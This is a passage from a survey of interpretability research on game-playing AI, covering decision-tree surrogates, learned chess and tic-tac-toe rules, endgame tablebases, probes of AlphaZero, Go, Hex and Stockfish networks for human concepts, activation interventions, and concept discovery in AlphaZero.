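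A program learns by self-play which patterns matter. It starts with simple ones, such as "There is a white stone next to this square", and joins them into larger ones. Each pattern has a weight, and the weights of those that fit a move add up to its score z. The probability of playing move a is then

exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. Training makes these probabilities imitate a tree search, as with AlphaZero's policy, but 100 or 200 games are enough to learn something useful. The resulting policy is far weaker than a neural network. It is also hard to read, because it can use several hundred patterns, many of which overlap.

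In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (2023), Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues turned such policies into decision trees for 43 games, including tic-tac-toe, Hex, chess and Go. Some trees output the raw score z, which means little except in comparison with other moves. Others place a move in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter of the legal moves, or estimate its chance of being the best one. The simplest trees are chains of the form "if this pattern fits, give this output; otherwise try the next pattern". In general, the easier the outputs were to read, the worse the trees played, although the differences were small in the 13 smallest games.

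The policy's training target also mattered. Some policies imitated the search's visit counts, which include visits spent on exploring, while others learned from the search's value estimates. In the 30 larger games, some trees with a single question, fitted to policies trained on value estimates, played about as well as trees ten questions deep fitted to policies trained on visit counts. A good readable imitation may therefore depend as much on which policy it imitates as on how long its rules are.

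Soemers and colleagues also used the trees to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which played against an unguided search in the 30 larger games. Both sides had one second per move. The table gives results for the trees with raw scores:

| Guide | Most patterns it can use | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 1 question deep | 1 | 64% |
| Tree, 3 questions deep | 7 | 70% |
| Tree, 5 questions deep | 31 | 66% |
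| Tree, 10 questions deep | 1,023 | 59% |
| Full policy | 472 to 852, depending on the game | 58% |

One pattern was enough to beat an unguided search. The full policy did worse on average than the small trees, probably because checking hundreds of patterns leaves less time to search. But its median win rate across the games was 69 per cent, the same as that of the three-level tree, so it probably did very badly in a few games.

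For tic-tac-toe, the one-question tree with raw scores contains this rule:

*If two enemy marks stand next to each other in a row or column and the third square is free, play there.*

This is sensible advice, but it misses diagonal threats and threats where the free square is in the middle. The pattern also gives every other move the same low score, including winning moves, so a player who relied on it would sometimes block instead of winning. It also requires a square diagonally beyond the move to be off the board, which is pointless because this is always true on a board of nine squares.

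In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. One tree first tests whether a move cuts between two enemy pieces. It gives such a move a 22 per cent chance of being the best, compared with 1 per cent for other moves, and Hex players know closely related tactics. A second tree first tests whether a move is on the opponent's edges, but it predicts "middle half" either way, with a probability of 98 or 93 per cent, so a player learns almost nothing from the test. A third tree strongly penalises any move in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it reflects the weak play of the searches that trained the policy, in which case the tree accurately describes a flaw in the policy.

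### Programs and logical rules

A decision tree can only test conditions that a person or a program has supplied. *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that generates these conditions as short programs. Genetic programming starts with random programs, keeps those that score well on some measure, and makes new ones by changing or combining them. The system scored each program by how often its condition held in the recorded positions. A decision tree then selected the programs that helped predict the player's moves.

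The player was a minimax search rather than a neural network. For tic-tac-toe the researchers recorded 319 of its moves in 100 games against a random opponent. Evolution produced 1,000 programs and the tree used 21. One path leads to the bottom-left square after three questions:

1. Is the top-left square mine? Yes.
2. Is the square below it empty or the opponent's? No.
3. If the opponent holds the bottom-left square, is the square above it empty? Otherwise, is the bottom-left square empty? Yes.

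A person would say "I have two in the left column and the third square is free." Once the first two questions are answered, the third is only whether the bottom-left square is empty.

The same method failed in Connect 4, where players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. It produced 2,000 programs from 439 recorded moves, and the decision tree used 379 of those programs as tests. Eberhardinger and colleagues call the tree and its paths too large and incomprehensible. A tree with 379 different tests has at least 380 leaves, so on average barely more than one recorded move reached each leaf, which means the tree mostly memorised its examples.

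One reason is that the programs refer to fixed squares, so a threat in a different place needs a different program. Tic-tac-toe has eight winning lines, and any of the three squares in a line can be the empty one, which makes 24 cases. Connect 4 has 69 lines of four, which makes 276. The researchers suggest rewarding programs that look at more squares and adding operations such as counting pieces.

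Logical rules avoid this repetition by using variables, so that one rule covers a bishop on any square. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, took seven patterns that an older program, PAL, had learned from examples labelled by a person. They changed the patterns so that each one suggests a move. Their rule for a pin says to move a piece if all of these conditions hold:

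- The piece is a bishop, rook or queen.
- The move is legal.
- After the move, the piece attacks an enemy piece.
- The enemy piece stands on a line between the moved piece and its own king.
- The enemy piece cannot move.

Suppose White has a bishop on f1 with a clear diagonal to b5, and Black has a knight on c6, a king on e8 and nothing on d7. Moving the bishop to b5 satisfies every condition, even if Black has a pawn on a6 that can take the bishop, because no condition covers whether the opponent can capture the piece that moves. The rule also misses some real pins, since a rook pinned by another rook can still move along the line between them.

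Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from online games. They measured how many centipawns worse the suggested moves were than the best moves according to Stockfish 14, which looked one ply ahead:

| Rule | Positions where it applies | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered check | almost none | 339 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 |
| Threat | 96% | 379 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 |
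| Check | 45% | 549 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 |
| Random move | 100% | 328 |

All seven rules did worse than random moves, but the comparison may be unfair. A rule can suggest up to three moves, and the measure adds their errors, counting the second at 63 per cent and the third at 50 per cent. Three suggestions that each lose 200 centipawns therefore count as an error of 426, whereas the random baseline seems to suggest only one move. Forks and skewers also arise in sharper positions than average, where any wrong move loses more. When Krishnan and Martens instead used Maia, a network trained to imitate human beginners, as the reference, five of the seven rules came closer to its choices than random moves did.

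Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, had a program, Popper, learn the rules itself. They gave it 1,297 moves by beginners as positive examples and moves the beginners had not made as negative ones. Popper searched for combinations of conditions that fit the positive examples but not the negative ones. On 100 further moves, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' choices than random play did, measured by Stockfish's evaluations. The paper's newest references are from 2023, so the work probably dates from about then.

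The board-game systems covered so far in this section imitate human beginners, a minimax search and policies built from weighted patterns. None imitates a strong neural network, so the results show what readable rules can express, but not whether such rules could imitate Leela or KataGo.

### Endgames where the right answer is known

A tree fitted to a neural network may be very long because the network has errors and quirks that no short rule can reproduce, or because the game itself has no short rules. Chess endgames with few pieces make it possible to separate these explanations. Computers have worked out the result of every such position by going backwards from checkmate, so researchers can fit trees to labels that contain no errors and study how long the rules must be.

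Ross Quinlan worked on this from the late 1970s. His algorithm, ID3, chose questions by how much information they gained, as in the captures example above. His *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes a task in which 49 yes-or-no attributes reduced 1.4 million chess positions to 715 distinct cases. Although the labels were exact, a tree that classified all the cases correctly had about 150 nodes. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts found trees of this kind hard to understand.

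The length of a decision tree depends heavily on the attributes it can test. Suppose White has a pawn running to promote, White's king is too far away to help, and it is White's turn. Black's king catches the pawn if it can reach the promotion square in no more moves than the pawn needs, counting a pawn on its starting square as one step further on. With an attribute that compares the two distances, the tree needs only one test. If it can test only ranks and files, it has to deal with up to 48 pawn squares, each with its own limits on where the king may stand, which makes it equally correct but too long to be usable.

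In Alen Shapiro's structured induction, developed in the 1980s, an expert broke a question such as "Can White win?" into smaller named questions, and ID3 produced a separate decision tree for each one. A person could then check the trees one at a time. The drawback was that the expert had to supply the structure.

Donald Michie, who led much of this research, argued that such rules were needed for safety as well as convenience. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Hayes-Michie aimed to produce rules that both computers and people can interpret, and considered it dangerous to automate functions such as air-traffic control without them. They also argued that experts are usually wrong to think they can state the rules they use, so a computer should learn from the experts' examples, as an apprentice does.

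Michie and Hayes-Michie also looked for endgames that might be beyond any human rules. One was king and two bishops against king and knight. John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it with a complete database, but a test showed that he had mastered only part of it. For king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions, they sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. The database gave the best move at every step, but even experts struggled to explain the purpose of the moves.

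Rules can be shorter if they don't have to reproduce the fastest win. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) automatically divided endgames such as king and queen against king and rook into stages. For each stage, a program learned a separate evaluator for use with minimax search. The aim was to reach each stage's goal reliably, as a human expert would, but not necessarily as quickly as possible.

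In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Matej Guid and colleagues had a program learn rules for mating with a bishop and knight, which can take 33 moves and which many strong players find difficult. An expert explained positions that the program got wrong, and the program had to take those explanations into account in its new rules. The result was an ordered list of goals, from giving mate, through squeezing the king towards a corner of the bishop's colour, down to bringing the knight closer. A player following the list pursues the highest goal that a short calculation shows to be achievable. Such a player may often disagree with the tablebase about the best move and still win.

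### When learned rules help people play

Most of these studies assume that a short rule will help the people who read it. Ai and colleagues tested the assumption with a program called MIPlain, which learned to win at noughts and crosses. The researchers supplied it with the concept of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. It learned three rules:

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
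2. To win in two, play a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
3. To win in three, play a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that your opponent has a reply that leaves you without a pair but able to use rule 2.

Rule 2 is exact, because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. But even in noughts and crosses, rule 3 is safe only when used with the other rules. Suppose you have the top-left and middle-right squares, and your opponent has the top-middle and bottom-middle ones. Rule 3 allows you to play bottom left, on the assumption that your opponent will block the left column. Instead, your opponent can take the centre and win. A player who tries the rules in order avoids this trap, because rule 2 comes first and leads to the centre, which wins.

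The first trials used the ordinary game and found no consistent effect. Most adults already played it well, and the researchers thought the schoolchildren in one group were overwhelmed. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has the same structure but which few people would recognise as the same game. A player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource.

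The main analysis included 58 people recruited online who started with middling scores, 29 in each of two groups. Everyone answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions with the correct moves shown, and answered 15 more questions. During practice, one group also saw the learned rules applied to each position in words and pictures.

The rules made no clear difference on wins in one move. On wins in two, the group that saw them did better than the other group (p = 0.028). On wins in three, it did worse after the training (p = 0.005). The harm is the firmer finding, because only its p-value remains significant when a common correction for testing three kinds of question lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017. A smaller trial with students, nine of whom were in the comparison, showed no significant effect.

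Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule must be short enough to learn and take less effort to apply than working out the move directly. Rule 1 saves no effort, because finding a winning move already means looking for a line to complete. Rule 2 replaces a search through the opponent's replies with a count of pairs. Rule 3 also saves effort in principle, but written in full it has seven parts. When participants described their strategies, the online group seldom mentioned more than two of these parts, and the students seldom more than four. People who remember only part of a rule may apply it wrongly and do worse than if they had never seen it.

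This account fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits of two and four parts from the same participants whose scores the limits are meant to explain. A stronger test would estimate the limits from one group and use them to predict how new rules affect another. The researchers also suggest teaching long rules in small steps, each with its own goal, much as the bishop-and-knight instructions do.

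## Testing whether a network represents human concepts

A surrogate can choose the same moves as a network while computing them differently. If a decision tree splits on the pawns around the king, that feature helps predict the network's evaluations, but the network may not compute anything like pawn cover. To check, researchers fit a small model, called a probe, to predict the concept from the network's activations.

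### Building a probe and checking it

McGrath and colleagues, who fitted AlphaZero's value with piece counts and Stockfish features, also probed its network for concepts. They define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop pair, for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Mobility can take many values.

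To build a probe, the researcher collects positions, computes the concept for each one with ordinary code, runs the network and records the activations at one layer. Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network produces 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in total. The probe is a weighted sum of them,

g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also passes the sum through the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise

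(1/N) · Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ · Σ |wᵢ|,

where cₙ is the concept's value in position n. The second term puts a price on every weight, so most weights end up at zero and the probe uses only a small part of the layer. The network itself doesn't change.

The probe then predicts the concept in 30,000 new positions. For concepts with many values, the score is r², the share of the variation that the probe explains. With an r² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions contain the concept, and the researchers rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time therefore scores 0.8.

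A probe's high score means little without comparisons, so researchers also fit the same probe to the raw input. The input is the position itself, so it already contains all the information about the concept, and the network's layers can only make that information easier to read. A weighted sum of piece locations can count pawns, but it can't tell whether a rook attacks a queen, because that depends on whether the squares between them are empty. If the probe does as well on the raw input as on layer 10, the network may not have computed anything relevant.

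Researchers also fit the probe to the same network before training, when its weights are random. Even then, the network combines its inputs in thousands of ways, and a probe may find the concept among them by chance. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained networks to play chess on small boards. In their 6×6 network, probes could detect a material advantage and a mate in one before training began. Without this comparison, they might have concluded that the network learned both concepts through self-play. The last check is to fit a probe to random labels. That probe should score about zero on new positions.

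### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed for the components of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and for 116 concepts they wrote themselves, such as forks, pins, contested files and features of pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 games in a database of human play. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer, in networks saved at different points in training. They plotted the scores for each concept as a surface over layers and training steps, which they call a what-when-where plot.

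In many of the plots, scores are low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and they often stay low until about 32,000 training steps. In networks trained for longer, scores rise steeply through the early layers and usually level off by about layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, r² exceeds 0.75 from layer 10 onwards in every network trained for at least 64,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar plots. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so human data cannot explain why these concepts became readable.

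One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Its score rose through the whole network, which suggests that the layers compute at least some consequences of the opponent's replies.

Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, the researchers found 12 in which the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can safely count a queen that is about to be captured, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

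Some probes failed: the one for the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop scored low even at its best, and the probes for a few other concepts scored near zero everywhere. Most of the failures involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights was the cause, since a board has more pawns than any other kind of piece and a concept that depends on all of them needs many weights. The same penalty could hide a concept that the network stores square by square. If the network marks a capturable queen at the queen's own square, a full probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares, but a sparse probe may keep only the weights for squares where queens are captured most often.

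Stockfish's overall threats score was also hard to read from the network, although specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, were easy to read. The network may evaluate threats differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the information over many activations.

In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, imbalance and material peaked in early layers and then fell sharply. Later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum. For imbalance, the first explanation fits the value regression, where imbalance had a weight close to zero.

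McGrath and colleagues warn that probing shows only correlation. A probe that scores well may be detecting something that tends to accompany the concept, and testing it on new positions doesn't help if the two are correlated there as well. Even if the network does encode the concept, probing doesn't show that this encoding affects the policy or the value.

A concept can also be hard to detect in a network that plays well. Hammersborg and Strümke's network for chess on a 4×5 board drew almost all its games against itself, as perfect players would, but their probes could barely detect whether the king was in check.

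### Annotators' words in Go

The chess concepts were all defined in code, but some ideas that players use are too vague to program. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used 458,182 comments that human reviewers had written on 9,524 games of Go. The median comment was 14 words long. For each of 30 Go terms, a probe was trained to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term. They tested two networks, one that imitated human games and one that had learned by self-play, and included 60 ordinary words for comparison.

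AUC measures how well the probe does. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random position whose comment contains the word than to a random one whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
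| Wall | Line of adjacent stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were much easier to predict from the trained network than ordinary words were, and easier to predict than from an untrained network with the same design. But "opponents", which names no pattern on the board, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues think this is because it appears alongside terms that do name patterns. A high score for "ko" could also come from the terms that appear with it.

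The low scores are just as hard to interpret. Reviewers often don't mention an atari that everyone can see, so even a perfect detector of ataris would be bad at predicting when they use the word. When the researchers wrote rules for cuts, eyes, ladders and walls and probed for those, the average score rose from about 0.7 to 0.96 in one network and 0.98 in the other.

Probes detected the rule-based patterns most easily in early layers and the reviewers' words most easily in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers hold abstractions like those in the comments. This is plausible, but reviewers comment on what matters in a position, and the late layers determine a policy network's move. A probe could therefore predict the words partly from information about which part of the board is urgent.

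### Reading a concept and using it in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested both whether a network represents a concept and whether the program plays as the concept requires. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. The concepts were nine patterns that beginners learn. The simplest is the bridge, two stones of one colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other to connect the stones.

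For each pattern, the team generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its stones scattered. They also made a copy of every board with the cells shuffled, using the same shuffle each time. A shuffled board contains the same information, but cells that were neighbours no longer are, so anything the network has learned about connections is useless. Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on real boards and its accuracy on shuffled ones. Probes detected two patterns at the edge of the board easily, but with low selectivity, probably because these patterns can appear in so few places that a probe can learn them without using anything the network has learned.

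Tests of whether the program can use a concept put it in positions where it loses unless it responds correctly. In a bridge test, the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells and the program must take the other. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help connect stones.

The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. A player should never waste a move on one, but the fully trained program still did so in 25 per cent of the tests. Probes also detected dead cells less well than other patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move when the result stays the same. Training rewards only winning, so a concept can be true, provable and useful to people but do little to help the network win.

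The program began to pass the tests before probes became more accurate at detecting the patterns. The search found the right replies first, and the network learned them later through self-play. Patterns that decide the game immediately were easiest to detect in the final layers, while those that matter only later in the game were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

However, as Lovering and colleagues point out, a program could pass every test of the connecting patterns by following the simpler rule of stopping the opponent's chain when it is about to win. They did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the same boards where the probe fails to detect one, so they showed only that the two sets of results agree in general, not board by board.

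### Probes on Stockfish's network

One study in Pálsson's dissertation probed Stockfish's network at its input and after the first layer. All the handcrafted terms scored higher after the first layer, though the increase ranged from very little for space to more than fourfold for "winnable". Material had the highest scores, and king safety and threats had the lowest. The low scores for king safety are probably due to known misjudgements in the handcrafted formula.

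In a later study in the dissertation, Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson measured how much a concept matters to playing strength. They trained six versions of Stockfish's network, each on data that excluded positions containing a certain concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
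| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was an invented one that should not matter. The loss in Elo had a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy of a linear probe on the normal network, but with only six concepts, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Probes could read the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, yet hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo twice as much. The drop in a probe's accuracy when training had left the concept out was more informative. When the probe was a small neural network, this drop had a correlation of 0.92 with the loss in Elo. But the method requires retraining the evaluator for every concept, which would take a great deal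 of compute for a network like Leela's.

They also built a case in which a linear probe gives the wrong answer. They trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers into 32 and then rebuild it, which it eventually did almost perfectly. Anything in the rebuilt position must have passed through the 32 numbers. As training went on, a linear probe on those numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the rebuilt positions showed the queen more and more reliably. A neural probe tracked the improvement. A linear probe's score can therefore fall because the network has packed the information more tightly rather than lost it.

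### Shuffled starting positions

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, drew a much stronger conclusion from falling scores. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is 79 tokens, which give the position as text followed by a candidate move. It has 18 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers in each layer.

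The researchers took positions for six strategic concepts from an existing test suite. They also had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. Chess960 starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled, which makes memorised openings useless. The transformer plays it far worse than normal chess.

They used three probes. The first looks for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept lie further than positions without it. The second is a logistic regression, the kind of yes-or-no probe described above. Both read only the token for the move. The third is a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the first two after training on normal chess:

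| Concept | Direction, normal chess | Direction, Chess960 | Logistic, normal chess | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
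| Central pawn play | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss on Chess960 as 10 to 20 per cent, but in their table it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages about 8. They conclude that the transformer relies on memorised configurations instead of general concepts.

Accuracy also fell in deeper layers. The direction probe was right 80 to 85 per cent of the time for the clearest concepts in layers 2 to 5, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers infer that early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers that determine the moves become "alien".

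The experiments don't establish that the network represents human concepts, because Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw input or for an untrained network. Layer 2 is close to the input, and the squares of the knight and pawns alone may be enough to recognise a knight outpost fairly well. If so, high scores in early layers would show only that those layers still resemble the board.

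The figure of 85 per cent may also overstate the early layers' performance. The direction probe has no threshold for deciding whether a position contains the concept, so its accuracy seems to be the share of pairs in which it ranks the position with the concept above the one without it. Ranking a pair is easier than classifying a single position. If the scores follow bell curves, the logistic probe's average of 76.5 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent on pairs.

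The drop in accuracy on Chess960 could come from the probes. A probe trained on normal games can rely on where pieces usually stand, which changes when the back rank does. It would then lose accuracy even if the transformer computed the concept equally well in both games. Probes trained on Chess960 alone were often even less accurate, but with 40 examples per concept, they had only 32 training examples in each round of cross-validation.

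In the deeper layers, the first two probes cannot detect information held in tokens other than the last, or in a form that a weighted sum misses. The neural probe should have detected both, but it averaged only 62.5 per cent on normal chess. It can in principle reproduce the logistic probe by ignoring every token except the last, so its lower score suggests a problem with its training. Its failure in layer 15 is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

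A concept can also be hard to read because the researcher's categories differ from the network's. Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a neural probe can read the state of each square from its middle layers with an error of about 2 per cent, but the network represents discs more as "mine or theirs" than as "black or white". A probe that uses a weighted sum of activations to detect black discs therefore works poorly, because the same activation means black on one turn and white on the next. It would do much better if the researcher relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

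In Go, the reviewers' words were easiest to read from late layers, as were the patterns in Hex that decide the game immediately. These games therefore don't show a general drift away from human concepts. The six concepts in the chess study are long-term plans, and in Hex such plans were clearest in the middle layers. The chess transformer may have finished using its six concepts by layer 15 of 18. The claim that the probes were too simple is also unproven, because nobody has yet recovered the concepts from the late layers with a better probe.

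### Changing the activations

To connect concepts with choices, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reads a policy from each layer of Leela's network and computes how much that policy's moves would change each Stockfish concept on average. If a layer gives 70 per cent probability to a move that raises mobility by 20 and 30 per cent to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for mobility is 0.7 · 20 − 0.3 · 10 = 11. However, strong moves often increase mobility, so a layer could have this preference without computing mobility.

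A direct test changes the activations and observes what happens to the output. Researchers call this an intervention, and there are three main kinds.

**Deletion** removes part of the activations. The researcher can set some of them to zero or remove only the direction a probe has found. Suppose a layer has two activations, (2, 1), and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The concept's reading is 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. If the network used the concept, its move or value should change.

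**Swapping**, also called activation patching, copies activations from the network's run on one position into its run on another. The researcher first runs the network on two positions that differ in one respect, such as whether a bishop can capture the queen. The researcher then reruns it on the first position, replacing the activations at one layer and square with those from the second. If the network now favours the move that suits the second position, the replaced activations carried information about the difference.

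**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the network's activations. Adding three times the direction in the example gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. If the direction represents danger to one's own king, the value should fall as the multiple grows, which is a more specific prediction than a general change in play.

Researchers changed Othello-GPT's activations until the probe decoded a board with one square altered. The network's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board, so it uses its representation of the board. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Adam Karvonen found in 2024 that a chess network trained only on the text of games also represents the board and uses it.

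The result doesn't hold for every network of this kind. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested models that continue a sequence of moves, using sequences designed to provoke illegal moves. The board that a probe read from a model's activations matched the true position more closely than the model's move predictions did. Training the model and the probe together hardly reduced the number of illegal moves. The model's predictions thus depended only weakly on information in its activations that could have prevented some of its errors.

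Interventions can also mislead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) notes that swapping may miss effects spread over several components, because changing any one of them does little. Deletion is often incomplete. Pálsson cites studies of other networks in which later layers recovered some of a deleted concept, and others in which deletion damaged unrelated information the network needed.

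McGrath and colleagues also warn that altered activations may be unlike any that occur in real play, and that the rest of the network may then produce nonsense. If Leela blunders after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of the concept or a more general disruption of the network. Deleting random directions of the same size helps to distinguish the two, since general disruption should cause blunders after those deletions too.

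Changing the board instead of the activations avoids strange internal states, but it rarely changes only one concept. Suppose White can capture a black queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen off the line saves it but exposes the king to check, and either effect could explain a change in the network's output.

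## Extracting unnamed concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

A probe can only look for a concept that someone has defined or labelled. If AlphaZero plays better than people partly because it uses ideas that players have no words for, probing for known concepts such as mobility and king safety will miss them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such ideas in AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

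The motive for extracting concepts goes beyond chess. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who said that people can still disagree with engines but have lost the ability to explain why. Anyone who relies on a program more capable than themselves can likewise accept or reject its answer but not judge it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the AlphaZero study as an example of how research on networks can pass knowledge back to people, in addition to serving trust and safety. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for programs that do science to pass on their knowledge too, so that people need not take their discoveries on authority.

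### Contrasting the chosen line with rejected ones

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer, much like a linear probe. Training a probe requires labelled positions, which nobody can provide for an unknown concept, so they use AlphaZero's tree search in place of labels.

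From a starting position, the search produces a line it prefers and other lines with lower values or fewer visits. The researchers run the network on each position in the chosen line and in a rejected one, and record the activations at one layer. Call the activations after t plies z⁺(t) for the chosen line and z⁻(t) for the rejected one. The concept vector is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T,

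where T is the length of the lines and ‖v‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' sizes regardless of sign. The concept must therefore score at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected one at every step. Keeping the norm small pushes most weights to zero, as the penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes does.

A vector of zeros also meets the conditions as written, so a working version needs a margin. Suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 higher and the layer has only three activations. After the first ply, the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, 1, 0), and after the second by (2, 0, 1). The weights (0, 1, 1) satisfy both conditions with a norm of 2. The weights (0.5, 0, 0) also satisfy both, but with a norm of 0.5, so the method selects them, and the concept depends only on the first activation.

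Some plans are meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reverse the inequality, so the concept is whatever the chosen line avoids. If a concept matters to only one player, they compare every second ply. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

Schut and colleagues narrow down the possible vectors by adding rejected lines that branch off later. In a line of ten plies, the last branch comes at ply 5. This gives a few dozen comparisons at most, while the layer they studied most closely has 16,384 activations. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will separate almost any two lines, so finding one proves little. They expect many of their candidates to be known concepts, or to fit only a single position.

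The method needs the search to supply lines to compare, because the network gives only a policy and a value for one position. The search may rank a line higher because of a consequence several moves away that the policy missed. The method also needs the network's activations, because the search keeps only priors, values and visit counts. A concept found this way applies to a plan rather than to a single position. It also depends on the search being right, and the line the search chose may be the worse one if the value function misjudges a whole subtree, as KataGo's does with large rings.

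### Filtering the candidates

To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers took positions from its games in which the final network and a version 75 Elo weaker preferred different moves. A gap of 75 Elo corresponds to an expected score of about 61 per cent for the stronger side, so the weaker version was still an excellent player.

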